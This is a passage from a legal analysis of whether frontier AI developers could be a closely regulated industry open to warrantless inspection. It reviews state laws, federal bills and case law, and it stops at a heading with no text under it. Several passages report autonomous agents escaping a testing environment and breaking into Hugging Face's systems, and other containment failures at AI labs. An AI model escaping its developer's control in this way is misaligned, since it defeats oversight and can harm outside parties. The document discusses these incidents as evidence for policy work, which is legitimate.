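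The New York Appellate Division, Third Department, reversed Marcelle on June 11, 2026, in *Super Smoke N Save LLC v New York State Cannabis Control Bd*. It read the statute together with the agency's regulations, although Marcelle had thought the regulations could not supply the missing authority. The regulations listed what inspectors could examine and did not let the agency break into locked areas. The court found these limits adequate, at least against a challenge to the law as written.

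The shops did not seriously dispute on appeal that cannabis was closely regulated, so neither ruling properly tested the point. Cannabis also has an obvious predecessor in liquor, as car dismantling did in the old junk trade. The case helps a government that wants to inspect a new industry, but it would help much less if the industry contested its status and had no such predecessor.

### Has the exception outgrown its limits?

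Critics think courts have made the exception far too easy to use. The Landmark Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that campaigns for limited government, argued this in an April brief supporting Frank Thompson, a Maine lobster fisherman who objects to state-required GPS tracking of his boat. The foundation urged the Supreme Court to hear his case and clarify the test.

Landmark's best point, which is close to Scalia's in *Patel*, is that licensing helped make junkyards closely regulated but counted for little with hotels. Lower courts have extended the exception to trades as varied as food production and taxidermy. Landmark predicts that courts will keep extending it as regulation grows, citing counts of federal regulations that rose from nearly 850,000 in 1997 to about 1,085,000 in 2018.

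Those totals are weaker evidence than Landmark suggests. After *Patel*, the rules have to set an industry apart from other businesses, so a general increase in regulation should not bring every industry within the exception. The greater risk is that a legislature could bring a harmless trade within it by writing a detailed code for that trade alone. The kennel case shows that some courts will resist this, but the Ninth Circuit's test gives an owner fewer grounds to object.

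In *Court rules cannabis inspections violated Fourth Amendment*, Woislaw (2025) praised Marcelle's decision a year before the appeals court reversed it. He wrote for the Pacific Legal Foundation, which litigates against government regulation, and complained that courts had applied the exception even to convenience stores and barbershops. He would allow warrantless inspections only of businesses that were subject to them in 1791, or that have no historical equivalent and are inherently dangerous, such as munitions factories.

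Governments reply that *Burger* is still the law after *Patel*, and the Sixth and Ninth Circuits agree. Governments also stress the purpose of inspections. Billings wanted to keep sex trafficking out of massage businesses, and the New York City sheriff's office told Marcelle that the city had about 3,600 unlicensed cannabis shops, many of them near schools. Kansas argued that surprise visits kept kennel owners "on their toes," and that owners who expected an inspector would hide violations.

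Kansas added that no boarding or training kennel had refused a routine inspection since 2018, which it took as proof that the system worked. But owners who refused committed a crime and could lose their licenses, so the figure is weak evidence of what they would do if they were free to refuse. The stronger reply is that lower courts have to follow *Burger*, even if critics think it required too little regulation for an industry to qualify.

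Landmark suggested that the Supreme Court could narrow the exception by defining pervasive regulation more precisely, making public danger decisive, or demanding a stronger government interest under the first *Burger* criterion. Making danger decisive would help lobster fishermen, and probably barbers and massage therapists too. It would help a new industry much less if a court believed that industry could cause serious harm. Woislaw's proposal has the same effect, because his exception for dangerous businesses with no historical equivalent could cover some industries that did not exist in 1791.

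## Inspection powers in American AI law

No American law written for frontier AI developers lets officials enter a business, or at least read its records, on the spot, as the inspection laws in the earlier cases did. By December 2026 three states had passed laws for these developers, although only California's was in force. All three laws require developers to publish or report information, and Illinois will also require them to hire outside auditors. Two bills in Congress would go further, and one would let the federal government demand a company's model weights.

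This section distinguishes four kinds of access. With disclosure, the developer writes the documents and officials read them. In an outside audit, a private firm examines the developer's records or systems. With access on demand, the developer must supply particular materials when officials ask for them. With unannounced entry, which the junkyard and kennel laws allowed, officials can arrive without warning and look for themselves.

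### California and New York rely on disclosure

California's SB 53 became law on September 29, 2025. It covers anyone who trains a "frontier model," meaning a general-purpose AI model that took more than 10^26 calculations to train, including any later fine-tuning. Most of its duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those that together with their affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

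The law mainly addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

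According to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, a large developer must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces these risks. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its own models internally. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

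The developer writes all of these documents. It can redact the published ones to protect trade secrets or security. It must keep the unredacted information for five years, but SB 53 gives officials no right to see it. In July 2025, a California State Assembly committee amended the bill to require annual audits from 2030. The final law requires large developers only to describe how they use third parties to assess risk.

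New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act uses the same thresholds as California's law and requires much the same documents, but it gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. *Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, reports that lawmakers had also passed an audit requirement, but that it was removed during months of negotiations with heavy industry influence.

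The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* mainly adds a filing requirement. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has filed a disclosure statement and paid its share of the cost of running a new office in the Department of Financial Services. The statement lists the company's major owners, its addresses and the people officials should contact, and the company must renew it at least every two years. The requirement somewhat resembles New York's registration system for junkyards, except that a developer does not have to show that it is fit to operate.

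The new office can write regulations, and the act specifically mentions "additional reporting or publication requirements" but not inspections. The office would have a weak case for creating an inspection power by regulation alone, since courts expect the statute itself to limit inspectors.

In both California and New York, only the attorney general can sue to enforce the main duties, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. California's penalties go up to $1 million per violation. New York's go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, and the new office can separately fine a company $1,000 a day for not filing its disclosure statement. Both states penalize missing or false documents, unreported incidents and breaches of a developer's own framework. A developer that turned an inspector away would not violate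 either law.

An attorney general can still subpoena records under general investigative powers, and SB 53 has a procedure for employees to report to the state.

An agency that relied on mandatory incident reports to decide when to investigate could miss a serious warning, because the reporting laws don't cover every event that officials need to hear about. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho 2026) describes an incident in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident. Under that law, losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and a model deceiving its developer counts only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois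 copied the definition.

### Illinois adds an outside audit

Illinois became the third state with a frontier AI law on July 6, 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) identify the annual audit as the law's main addition to what California and New York require. Most of the law takes effect at the start of 2027, but the audit requirement begins in 2028.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a large developer to hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor gets "access to all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. The developer can require the auditor to read sensitive material on the developer's premises and can restrict copying and note-taking. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay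 cannot depend on the result.

The auditor checks whether the developer has published the required documents, followed its own framework and set up proper internal controls. It does not have to decide whether the framework is good enough, so a company that follows a weak framework could pass.

State officials see less than the auditor does. The developer sends a redacted report to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. Both may also request the report, again "with redactions." If officials obtain unredacted reports or auditors' working papers, the act exempts those documents from public records requests. Legislators apparently expected that officials might obtain this material, perhaps by subpoena, but did not give them a right to it.

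In Illinois, a developer that skips the required audit faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones. The state also bars its cities from regulating frontier models, which rules out a local inspection ordinance like the one Los Angeles wrote for hotels.

The Fourth Amendment restricts the government rather than private firms, but it can apply to a private audit if the auditor acts as the government's agent. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court applied the Amendment to drug tests by private railroads because federal rules required some of the tests and encouraged others, although it upheld the tests. A developer could argue that the same reasoning covers an auditor that the law forces it to admit. The argument looks weak in Illinois, where the developer picks the auditor, sets the security rules and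 redacts the report before officials read it. It would be stronger if the government licensed the auditors and received their findings directly.

### The FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) would set up that kind of audit. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the bill on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees. The legislative tracker LegiScan (2026) showed no further action by early September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current session ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

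The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses different financial thresholds from the state laws. A developer is "large" if, over the previous three years, it had revenue above $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. It is "very large" if it had revenue above $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. The lower revenue threshold would cover a young company that spends heavily on training but sells little.

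Large developers would need an annual audit much like the one in Illinois, but the auditor could see "all materials, records, personnel, systems" and other information reasonably necessary for the job. The Illinois law refers only to materials. The wider access could matter. Goyal and colleagues tested how well an auditor could tell whether a developer had reported a model's real answer or substituted its answer to a different input. Their tests used small models, but access to the models' internal layers was decisive. An auditor who saw only documents could not run such a test.

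Very large developers would also have to hire an "independent verification organization," a private body licensed by the Commerce Department. The developer would have to give it "timely access upon request to unredacted materials, records, personnel, systems" and other necessary information. The organization would judge whether the developer's safeguards were adequate, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. At least every six months, it would send its findings to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time.

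The bill would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security require an extra assessment "at any time," for example after a safety incident. This is the nearest the bill comes to a surprise inspection, but a private organization would still conduct the assessment, and the bill would not require it to be unannounced.

The developer and the verification organization would also have to give the Under Secretary and the U.S. Attorney General "access to the unredacted assessment report and supporting materials upon request." The clause covers only this material. This duty is not among those that carry the bill's fine of up to $1 million a day. If a developer refused, the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction, and the developer could raise its objections there before facing a penalty. That resembles the precompliance review that *Patel* required, so this clause probably would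 not need the closely regulated industry exception.

The bill's emergency powers are much stronger than its inspection powers. If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order its developer to stop training it, releasing it or using it internally. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the Secretary could issue it without notice if the danger was too urgent to wait. A final order could last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it after making new findings. Violators would face fines of up to $10 million a day, and up to ten years in prison if they acted willfully. But the bill would not let officials enter a data center to check that the company had stopped. They would have to rely on the verification organization, a whistleblower or a warrant.

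Its definition of a critical safety incident is also wider than the states'. Losing control of a model would count even if nobody was hurt. OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the Hugging Face breach fell outside this definition.

### The Risk Evaluation Act

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, proposed a more direct role for the government. The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would create a testing program in the Department of Energy and require every developer above the 10^26 threshold to take part. A developer would have to give the Energy Secretary, "on request, materials and information necessary to carry out the program." The bill's examples include the system's code, training data, model weights and detailed information about its training.

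No one could release a covered system without complying, and violators would pay at least $1 million a day, with no stated maximum. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. The department would have to recommend permanent oversight, including any licensing requirements.

The sponsors introduced the bill on September 29, 2025, and it was referred to the Senate Commerce Committee the same day. As of June 2026, the bill tracker LegisLetter listed no later action. A longer draft on the website of Sen. Blackburn's office shares two section headings with the bill, so the idea has attracted at least some interest elsewhere in the Senate.

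This bill would be much easier to challenge under the Fourth Amendment than the FRONTIER Act. It gives developers no procedure for objecting that a request is too broad, and it fines them for each day of a violation. The Supreme Court struck down the hotel ordinance in *Patel* because it lacked such a procedure, and demanding model weights and training data is far more intrusive than inspecting a guest register. Unless a court interpreted the bill to require a hearing, the government would probably have to show that frontier AI development is a closely regulated industry.

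The government could also defend the demand as a condition of releasing a model, since *See* did not rule out inspections under licensing programs. But the bill would cover a developer as soon as it took steps to begin a training run. It would fine the developer for withholding materials even if it never planned to release the model, and a release condition would not justify that fine. The kennel ruling also makes it risky to treat a release condition as consent to inspection.

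Congress could remove much of the problem by letting a developer ask a judge to narrow a request before fines begin. The Department of Energy would then have something close to an administrative subpoena, which is enough to obtain files. The bill does not authorize entry, so officials would receive copies of the weights but could not use the bill to visit the data center where the company keeps them.

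### Testing by agreement

The federal government already tests some frontier models with their developers' consent. In August 2024 the U.S. AI Safety Institute, a Commerce Department body later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. In June 2026, CQ Roll Call reporter Mollenkamp wrote that President Donald Trump had just signed an executive order establishing voluntary reviews of frontier AI by federal agencies.

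Because these arrangements rest on consent, they need no warrant, but a company can generally refuse, limit what it shares or withdraw. Companies have reasons to cooperate, including protecting their reputation and learning about dangerous flaws, but those reasons are weakest when a company has something to hide.

Private testing works similarly. Brundage and colleagues found that when developers give outsiders access to nonpublic information, they usually do so under custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. Developers can heavily influence the timing and scope of the work and what the outsiders publish.

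The only outside investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how narrow such access can be. According to Goyal and colleagues, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices and could address only seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact any nonpublic information from their report. None of the three state laws would have entitled officials to see even this much.

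### Where each measure falls

| Measure | Status | Kind of access | What officials can see |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Disclosure | Published documents and confidential reports |
| New York RAISE Act | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | Disclosure | Published documents, confidential reports and ownership details |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Mostly from January 1, 2027; audits from 2028 | Disclosure and outside audit | The same kinds of reports, plus a redacted audit report |
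| FRONTIER Act | In House committees as of September 2026 | Disclosure, outside audit and limited access on demand | Unredacted assessments of very large developers, with supporting materials |
| Risk Evaluation Act | In a Senate committee as of June 2026 | Access on demand | Code, training data, model weights and training details |
| Federal testing agreements | Voluntary | Access by consent | Whatever the developer agrees to share |

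None of these measures provides for unannounced entry. The European Union's AI Act, by contrast, lets the European Commission demand access to a general-purpose AI model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

The lack of an entry clause matters more than the size of the penalties. Even if a court decided that these laws regulated AI developers closely enough for the exception to apply, no statute would authorize officials to inspect them.

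### Federal efforts to override state laws

States might soon be unable to add inspection powers. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order targeting state AI regulation. Among other things, it told the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state laws in court. Days later, New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act, according to the National Law Review. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so a general override would have to come from Congress.

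Obernolte and Trahan proposed the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* in a 269-page discussion draft in June 2026. According to Mollenkamp, it would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years, an idea that had already drawn significant opposition. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* explains that the FRONTIER Act turned one part of that draft into a bill. Its override of state law has no expiration date.

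The FRONTIER Act would stop states from adopting or enforcing laws that place "new substantive obligations" on AI developers regarding disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside auditing or incident reporting. The word "new" leaves some doubt about whether the clause covers laws that states have already passed, but the sponsors' intention is clearer, because the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office lists the California, New York and Illinois laws as examples of what the clause targets. State attorneys general could still opt in to receive federal reports and sue for federal penalties.

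The override would probably also block a state inspection law aimed at catastrophic risk. It covers any assessment of a developer's safety practices "by a person other than its developer," and any requirement to hand over model weights, training data or source code for that purpose. A state might argue that its own inspector is not a "person," but that argument looks weak because the bill refers to audits and evaluations so broadly. States could still enforce general laws that do not target AI developers, so a fire inspector could visit a data center, with a warrant if the company refused.

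## Whether frontier AI development would qualify

No court appears to have decided whether frontier AI development is a closely regulated industry. Under the laws in force in December 2026, it probably does not qualify. Developers need no license, and the few rules written specifically for them are recent and mainly require them to publish and report information. A law that licensed developers and set detailed safety rules could well change that.

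Legal scholars have written very little on the question, and the closest work addresses related questions. Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, asks whether the government could make cloud companies report on customers who train AI models. She analyzes such searches under the doctrines on private searches, information shared with third parties, and consent, rather than the closely regulated industry exception. Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*, expect privacy concerns to hinder government checks on how companies use AI chips, but they don't discuss the exception. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, examine how companies might challenge an AI licensing law in court, but don't discuss the Fourth Amendment.

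Government publications have not addressed whether frontier AI development would qualify as a closely regulated industry. The Trump administration's March 2026 recommendations to Congress on AI never mention the Fourth Amendment, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Fourth Amendment Gap in the National AI Framework* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* covers two emerging issues, but not the inspection of developers.

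### Which industry?

A court would first have to decide what the industry is. As the Tenth Circuit's kennel decision showed, a narrow definition can keep the government from relying on stricter rules for related businesses. The government could propose defining the industry as all of AI, the training of frontier models, or the large data centers where that training happens.

AI as a whole is too broad to count as a closely regulated industry. Hospitals, banks and law firms use it, and many small companies train models that nobody considers dangerous. When the U.S. Supreme Court refused to allow warrantless workplace inspections in *Barlow's*, it contrasted the workplace safety law with statutes that "apply only to a single industry." A law covering everyone who makes or uses AI would be much more like the workplace safety law than like a single-industry statute.

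Large data centers are easier to define and find, but many do work unrelated to frontier AI. They are also not closely regulated. Morgan Lewis' *Global Data Center Projects Face Expanding US National Security Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the United States has no comprehensive framework for them, only a growing collection of rules on investment, data protection, exports and supply chains.

Data centers raise another problem because the company that owns the chips may not be the one training the model. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes using cloud companies to help regulators supervise developers, and notes that they can already cut off a customer's computing power. But even if a cloud company had chosen to enter a closely regulated trade, its customers might not have. Lu argues that customers who encrypt their data can keep a reasonable expectation of privacy in it even when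 it is stored on someone else's machines.

The industry is best defined as the training of frontier models, though its boundary is hard to draw. The Center for American Progress calls the frontier a moving benchmark, because a frontier model is one that matches or exceeds the most advanced models of its day. It names OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind as the clear American leaders and says Meta, Nvidia and Microsoft are also developing such models. Under such a definition, a company slightly behind the leaders could not be sure whether the law covered it.

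The state laws avoid that uncertainty with a fixed threshold of 10^26 operations. But as computing power becomes cheaper, more companies will cross it, including some whose models are no longer close to the frontier. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) says that policymakers intend such thresholds to rise over time. *Certified Safe* (Salvador, 2024) warns that a compute threshold may not filter out safe models. Each harmless model a law covers makes it harder to argue that everyone above the threshold belongs to one dangerous industry. The state laws limit this problem by applying most of their duties only to developers with high revenue, although revenue measures a company's size rather than its danger.

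Even a good definition would cover only part of a large company. The exception might cover Google's model training but not its advertising business, just as the federal liquor laws did not authorize a general search of a dealer's premises.

An AI company can also enter a trade that is already closely regulated. *Curing Administrative Search Decay* (Hans 2018) considers the data that governments obtained from Uber and Airbnb after those companies moved into transportation and housing. An AI company that ran commercial trucks could likewise face truck inspections, but they would not make its model training closely regulated.

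### The rules as they stand

No American law in force requires a license to train or release a frontier model. New York's filing requirement, which starts in January 2027, will come closest, but it involves no check on a developer's fitness.

The federal government has applied pressure that sometimes looks like licensing. President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 set up a voluntary review of new models before release. HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) calls the review "not-so 'voluntary'" because the government could respond to a refusal with immediate export controls. Paul Lekas of the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group, said the industry wanted to avoid "a one-off license process," according to PYMNTS. However, Just Security points out that the order expressly creates no mandatory licensing, and that the administration could not have imposed it without statutory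 authority.

A court would probably give this informal pressure little weight, because the exception depends on rules clear enough to tell a business what officials may inspect. In July, the Cato Institute (2026) complained that the White House process offered almost no published reasoning or opportunity to appeal.

The state laws are a better basis for the government's case. They apply only to frontier developers, so they set the industry apart from other businesses, as the hotel rules in *Patel* did not. The government could also fairly argue that California requires more paperwork from a frontier developer than New York required from a junkyard.

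But *Burger* also relied on fitness checks and on 140 years of supervising junk shops. California mostly regulates what developers disclose about their safety practices and largely lets them choose those practices. Current AI laws are closer to the record-keeping rules for sexually explicit material, which the Third Circuit found too light to make an industry closely regulated, than to the detailed rules for massage businesses that satisfied the Ninth Circuit. They would be even less likely to qualify under New York's stricter constitutional test.

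The laws are also very new, and only California's is in force. Federal officials had inspected quarries for more than a decade before the Waukesha case, but no American official has a comparable history of inspecting AI developers. This lack of history would count against the government in the Fifth and Tenth Circuits.

But under the mining decision, a court cannot treat newness as decisive. The government could also argue, following the Kansas kennel ruling, that what matters is whether the industry was new when regulation began. Salvador wrote in 2024 that no model had yet passed the federal reporting threshold of 10^26 operations, and California adopted the same figure about a year later. If the industry is defined as training above that threshold, California began regulating it almost as soon as it existed.

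Only three states have frontier AI laws, and none allows surprise inspections, so the government would have even less support from other states' laws than Kansas had for its kennel inspections. The European Union's power to demand access to a model might persuade a judge that close supervision is reasonable, but American courts have mainly compared states with one another.

A company that started training frontier models today would know it had to publish a safety framework, but nothing in these laws would lead it to expect inspectors. Federal restrictions on exporting AI models also surprised developers. In June, the Cato Institute (2026) wrote that "no one saw this coming" and that the possibility of such restrictions had not been shaping the companies' decisions.

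The government could answer that these developers are unusually well informed and that their leaders have asked for supervision. Salvador cites OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei among the supporters of approval regulation, in which a company must show that a product is safe before selling it. Bernabei and colleagues note that Altman told a Senate hearing that the United States should lead in creating an international agency to verify the use of computing power. Executives who have made such proposals could hardly be surprised by a licensing law. But Congress has not passed such a law, so their companies do not yet work under one, and supporting safety approvals does not imply accepting warrantless searches.

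### Does AI resemble an older regulated trade?

In *Burger*, New York could rely on the long history of the junk trade. The government would benefit from a similar predecessor for AI.

People who propose AI regulation compare AI to many other industries. Belfield likens frontier AI to nuclear energy and to the pharmaceutical, biotechnology, defense and chemical industries. Mark and Scher suggest borrowing certification from the aviation regulator, staged approval from the drug regulator and accident prevention from the nuclear regulator.

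These comparisons concern risk and how to manage it, not the work itself. Junkyards were an easy case because their operators did the same work as an older trade, but training a model does not involve handling uranium or manufacturing drugs. The closest older trade is probably software development, which has no tradition of licensing or warrantless inspection.

Some of these older industries also came under strict regulation only after people had died. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine after testing its flavor, appearance and fragrance, but not its toxicity. The medicine contained a poison used as antifreeze, and more than 100 people died. According to Salvador, Congress responded in 1938 by letting the Food and Drug Administration inspect factories and requiring companies to submit evidence that new drugs were safe. Mark and Scher write that the government created the Federal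 Aviation Administration after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon in 1956.

Mark and Scher argue that acting on AI only after a disaster may be too late. This is a good reason for Congress to act early, but a court would then have less evidence of danger than courts had for mines, where a long record of fatal accidents helped justify warrantless inspections.

Nuclear power is the most useful comparison because of the Supreme Court's remark about it in the mining case. Belfield adds that frontier training resembles nuclear power in relying on expensive, visible infrastructure and a highly concentrated supply chain. He reports that many steps in the AI supply chain involve only one to three companies, while each item on the international list of controlled nuclear goods has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

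But nuclear power began under government control, while frontier AI began mainly in private companies. Bernabei and colleagues report that industry led 32 of the 35 most significant machine learning breakthroughs of 2022. A nuclear company also needed a federal license to obtain some of its materials, while American AI developers need no comparable license to buy chips in the United States. Belfield proposes letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they accept oversight. Such a law would make the nuclear comparison much stronger.

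### How dangerous is the work?

Developers would rely heavily on the U.S. Supreme Court's point about hotels in *Patel*, that people can put almost any business premises to "nefarious ends." Frontier models are general-purpose software that people use for writing, programming and research, so criminal misuse of a model might seem no different from criminal use of a hotel room.

The comparison with hotels is imperfect because junkyards counted as risky for giving car thieves a market. What a business's customers or suppliers do can therefore matter if the business contributes enough to the harm. For AI, the government would need evidence that frontier models make serious crimes considerably easier or that developing the models is dangerous in itself.

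The evidence on weapons is mixed. In its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated the model as reaching its threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons (kinds that already exist), which is lower than its threshold for novel ones. The government would cite the card as a developer's own warning, but the card records Anthropic's judgment about a risk and does not show that anyone has used the model to make a weapon.

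Developers could cite a randomized trial by Hong and colleagues (February 2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. It tested 153 novices in a real laboratory and found that help from AI models did not significantly affect whether they completed a core set of biology tasks. Unlike a company's risk assessment, the trial is direct evidence of what people could do.

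The two findings are compatible because the trial used models from mid-2025, while Anthropic assessed a model more than a year newer. The trial also studied novices, so it provides little evidence of how much a model might help someone with scientific training. The lack of a significant difference does not rule out a small one. A court should therefore not treat the trial as proof that current models are safe. An equally careful trial of current models would be more useful than either piece of evidence.

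Newer evidence comes from computer security, where Anthropic's Mythos model showed an advanced ability to find and exploit software flaws on its own. The James Madison Institute says this seems to have led the White House to consider reviewing models before release. The same ability also helps companies find and repair flaws in their own software, so a developer could still argue that the danger depends on who uses the model.

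That argument is weaker for the containment failures of summer 2026. According to LawAI (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the British government's AI Security Institute all announced serious failures to contain AI agents within a few weeks of each other, including the Hugging Face breach in July. OpenAI's agents escaped while the company was testing them, without a criminal customer misusing them. This makes the risk more like gas in a mine than crime in a hotel. The failures are also hard to blame on one careless company, because one of the four organizations was a government body that studies AI safety.

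These incidents are much less serious than the accidents that led to mine inspections. The Hugging Face breach did not count as a critical safety incident under California's law. The government would have to base its argument on possible future harm, as the Supreme Court did when it mentioned the potential dangers of nuclear power.

Developers' own statements would help the government show that frontier AI development is dangerous. A company that has publicly warned about chemical weapons risks from its models will struggle to persuade a judge that its business poses no more risk than a hotel. It could reply that it publishes the risks together with the safeguards that reduce them. It could also warn that companies will write less frank risk assessments if courts use them to reduce companies' privacy. That concern is sensible, but it does not reduce the risks the company has described.

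The evidence, mainly the containment failures, probably supports the view that frontier development poses a clear and significant risk. But danger alone does not make an industry closely regulated. Courts also look for extensive regulation, which frontier developers do not yet face.

### Code and the First Amendment

AI developers write code, and their models produce text and images. Developers could therefore raise First Amendment objections that the owners in the four Supreme Court cases could not, because those owners' liquor, gun, mining and junkyard businesses did not produce speech.

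The law on whether code is speech is unsettled. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of State*, a researcher wanted to publish an encryption algorithm and its source code, but the government classified encryption software with weapons and required a license to export it. A federal trial court agreed that his software was speech. Mark and Scher stress that *Bernstein* is not binding precedent, and that later courts have distinguished between the ideas that code expresses and the functions it performs.

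They conclude that the First Amendment probably protects the algorithms used to train AI, because engineers read, discuss and improve them. They think it probably does not protect model weights, because weights instruct a machine and people do not use them to exchange ideas. The distinction is convincing for a file of weights on its own. But an inspection would probably also cover training code and research notes, because they explain how a developer made the model.

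The courts' tests for close regulation do not depend on whether a business produces speech. But a developer could use the First Amendment to attack the regulation on which the exception depends, as the producers of sexually explicit material did. If a court struck down an AI licensing requirement, the government would lose much of its evidence that the industry was closely regulated.

Mark and Scher expect a licensing law to survive such a challenge if it includes enough procedural protection for developers. They are more doubtful about a law that classified AI research, since courts presume that direct bans on publication are unconstitutional. Congress would therefore face less legal risk if it licensed the training and release of models without restricting the publication of research.

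Reporting rules raise a smaller problem. Lu argues that the government can usually require companies to disclose plain facts, such as how much computing power a customer used, but has a weaker case for requiring them to judge whether a model could be used maliciously, which is partly subjective. Lu is writing about cloud companies, but developers could make the same argument against having to publish assessments of catastrophic risk. Those assessments are central to the state laws, so the current evidence of close regulation could be challenged too.

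Expression could also affect how much privacy a court thinks a developer may reasonably expect, because inspectors might see unpublished ideas and users' conversations with a chatbot. A developer could compare those conversations to the medical records in the Fifth Circuit's ruling on doctors, though the argument would be less persuasive for logs of chip use or safety test results.

### What a licensing law would change

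Salvador's proposal, modeled on aircraft certification, shows how detailed a licensing law could be. A company planning to train a model above a compute threshold would need the regulator's authorization. It would have to describe the model, estimate how the model's abilities would develop, and let the regulator verify the company's security measures. The regulator would monitor training and, during it, agree with the company on safety requirements and experiments to test whether they were met. The company could release the model only after meeting those requirements, and would have to follow further safety rules afterward.

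The table compares the present law with a detailed federal law of this kind.

| Factor | Law in December 2026 | Federal licensing law |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing | None | Required before training and release |
| Detail of the rules | Mainly disclosure and reporting | Security, training, testing and release |
| Length of regulation | About a year | Short at first |
| Similar laws elsewhere | Three states, none allowing surprise inspections | Less important if the federal law applies nationwide |
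| Notice to those entering | Of reporting duties, not inspections | Clear for new companies, weaker for existing ones |
| Danger | Serious but disputed | The same evidence, with findings by Congress |

Findings by Congress could matter a great deal. In the mining case, Congress's statements about dangerous mines did not name the quarry's trade. The U.S. Supreme Court answered in a footnote that the law was "narrowly and explicitly directed at inherently dangerous industrial activity," and that including quarries was presumptively the same as finding them inherently dangerous. Congress could likewise write a law that covered only frontier training and explain why it considered the work dangerous. But the mining findings rested on extensive evidence of accidents, and *Patel* has since shown that the Court will judge for itself whether an industry is risky.

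The small number of developers would also help the government. Belfield expected that regulators could concentrate on 5 to 10 very large companies, each doing only one or two frontier training runs a year. Such companies have lawyers who follow new legislation, and the companies could help write the rules. They would know far more about a licensing law than the owner of a motel or kennel might know about a local ordinance. Wealth and good legal advice make it harder for a company to claim that it did not know about the rules, but they do not reduce its Fourth Amendment rights.

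The main legal objection would be Brennan's point about bootstrapping, which would be particularly strong if Congress introduced licensing and warrantless inspections together. A court could test the objection by considering the law without its inspection clause. If the law still controlled who could train a frontier model, how they had to secure it and which tests it had to pass, the industry would be closely regulated for reasons other than the inspections. If only registration and reporting remained, the claim that the industry was closely regulated would rest mostly on the inspection clause itself.

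A detailed law would pass this test, and the Ninth Circuit, where the leading developers are based, would probably accept the industry as closely regulated. The Fifth and Tenth Circuits would also consider the lack of any history of warrantless inspections, but evidence of a substantial new danger could make up for it. In any circuit, the government's case would be weakest just after the law took effect, when companies that entered the business under lighter rules could argue that they had never chosen a closely regulated trade.

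Congress could reduce that risk by introducing licensing first and adding inspections once the rules were established. New York did something similar with its junkyards, adding the inspection clause six years after the original law.

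## Whether inspections of AI developers must be a surprise

If Congress licensed frontier developers and a court accepted them as closely regulated, the government would still have to meet the second *Burger* criterion by showing that it needed warrantless inspections for its rules to work. In the earlier cases, it argued that owners would use any warning to hide violations.

How well that argument works for AI depends on what inspectors want to see. A company can't clear out a large data center overnight, but it can copy a model to another building in less than half an hour. The argument also depends on what traces the company would leave, because an inspector who arrives late may still be able to use them to work out what happened.

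Even where surprise is essential, the government has to explain why inspectors could not get an ex parte warrant first.

### Chips and data centers

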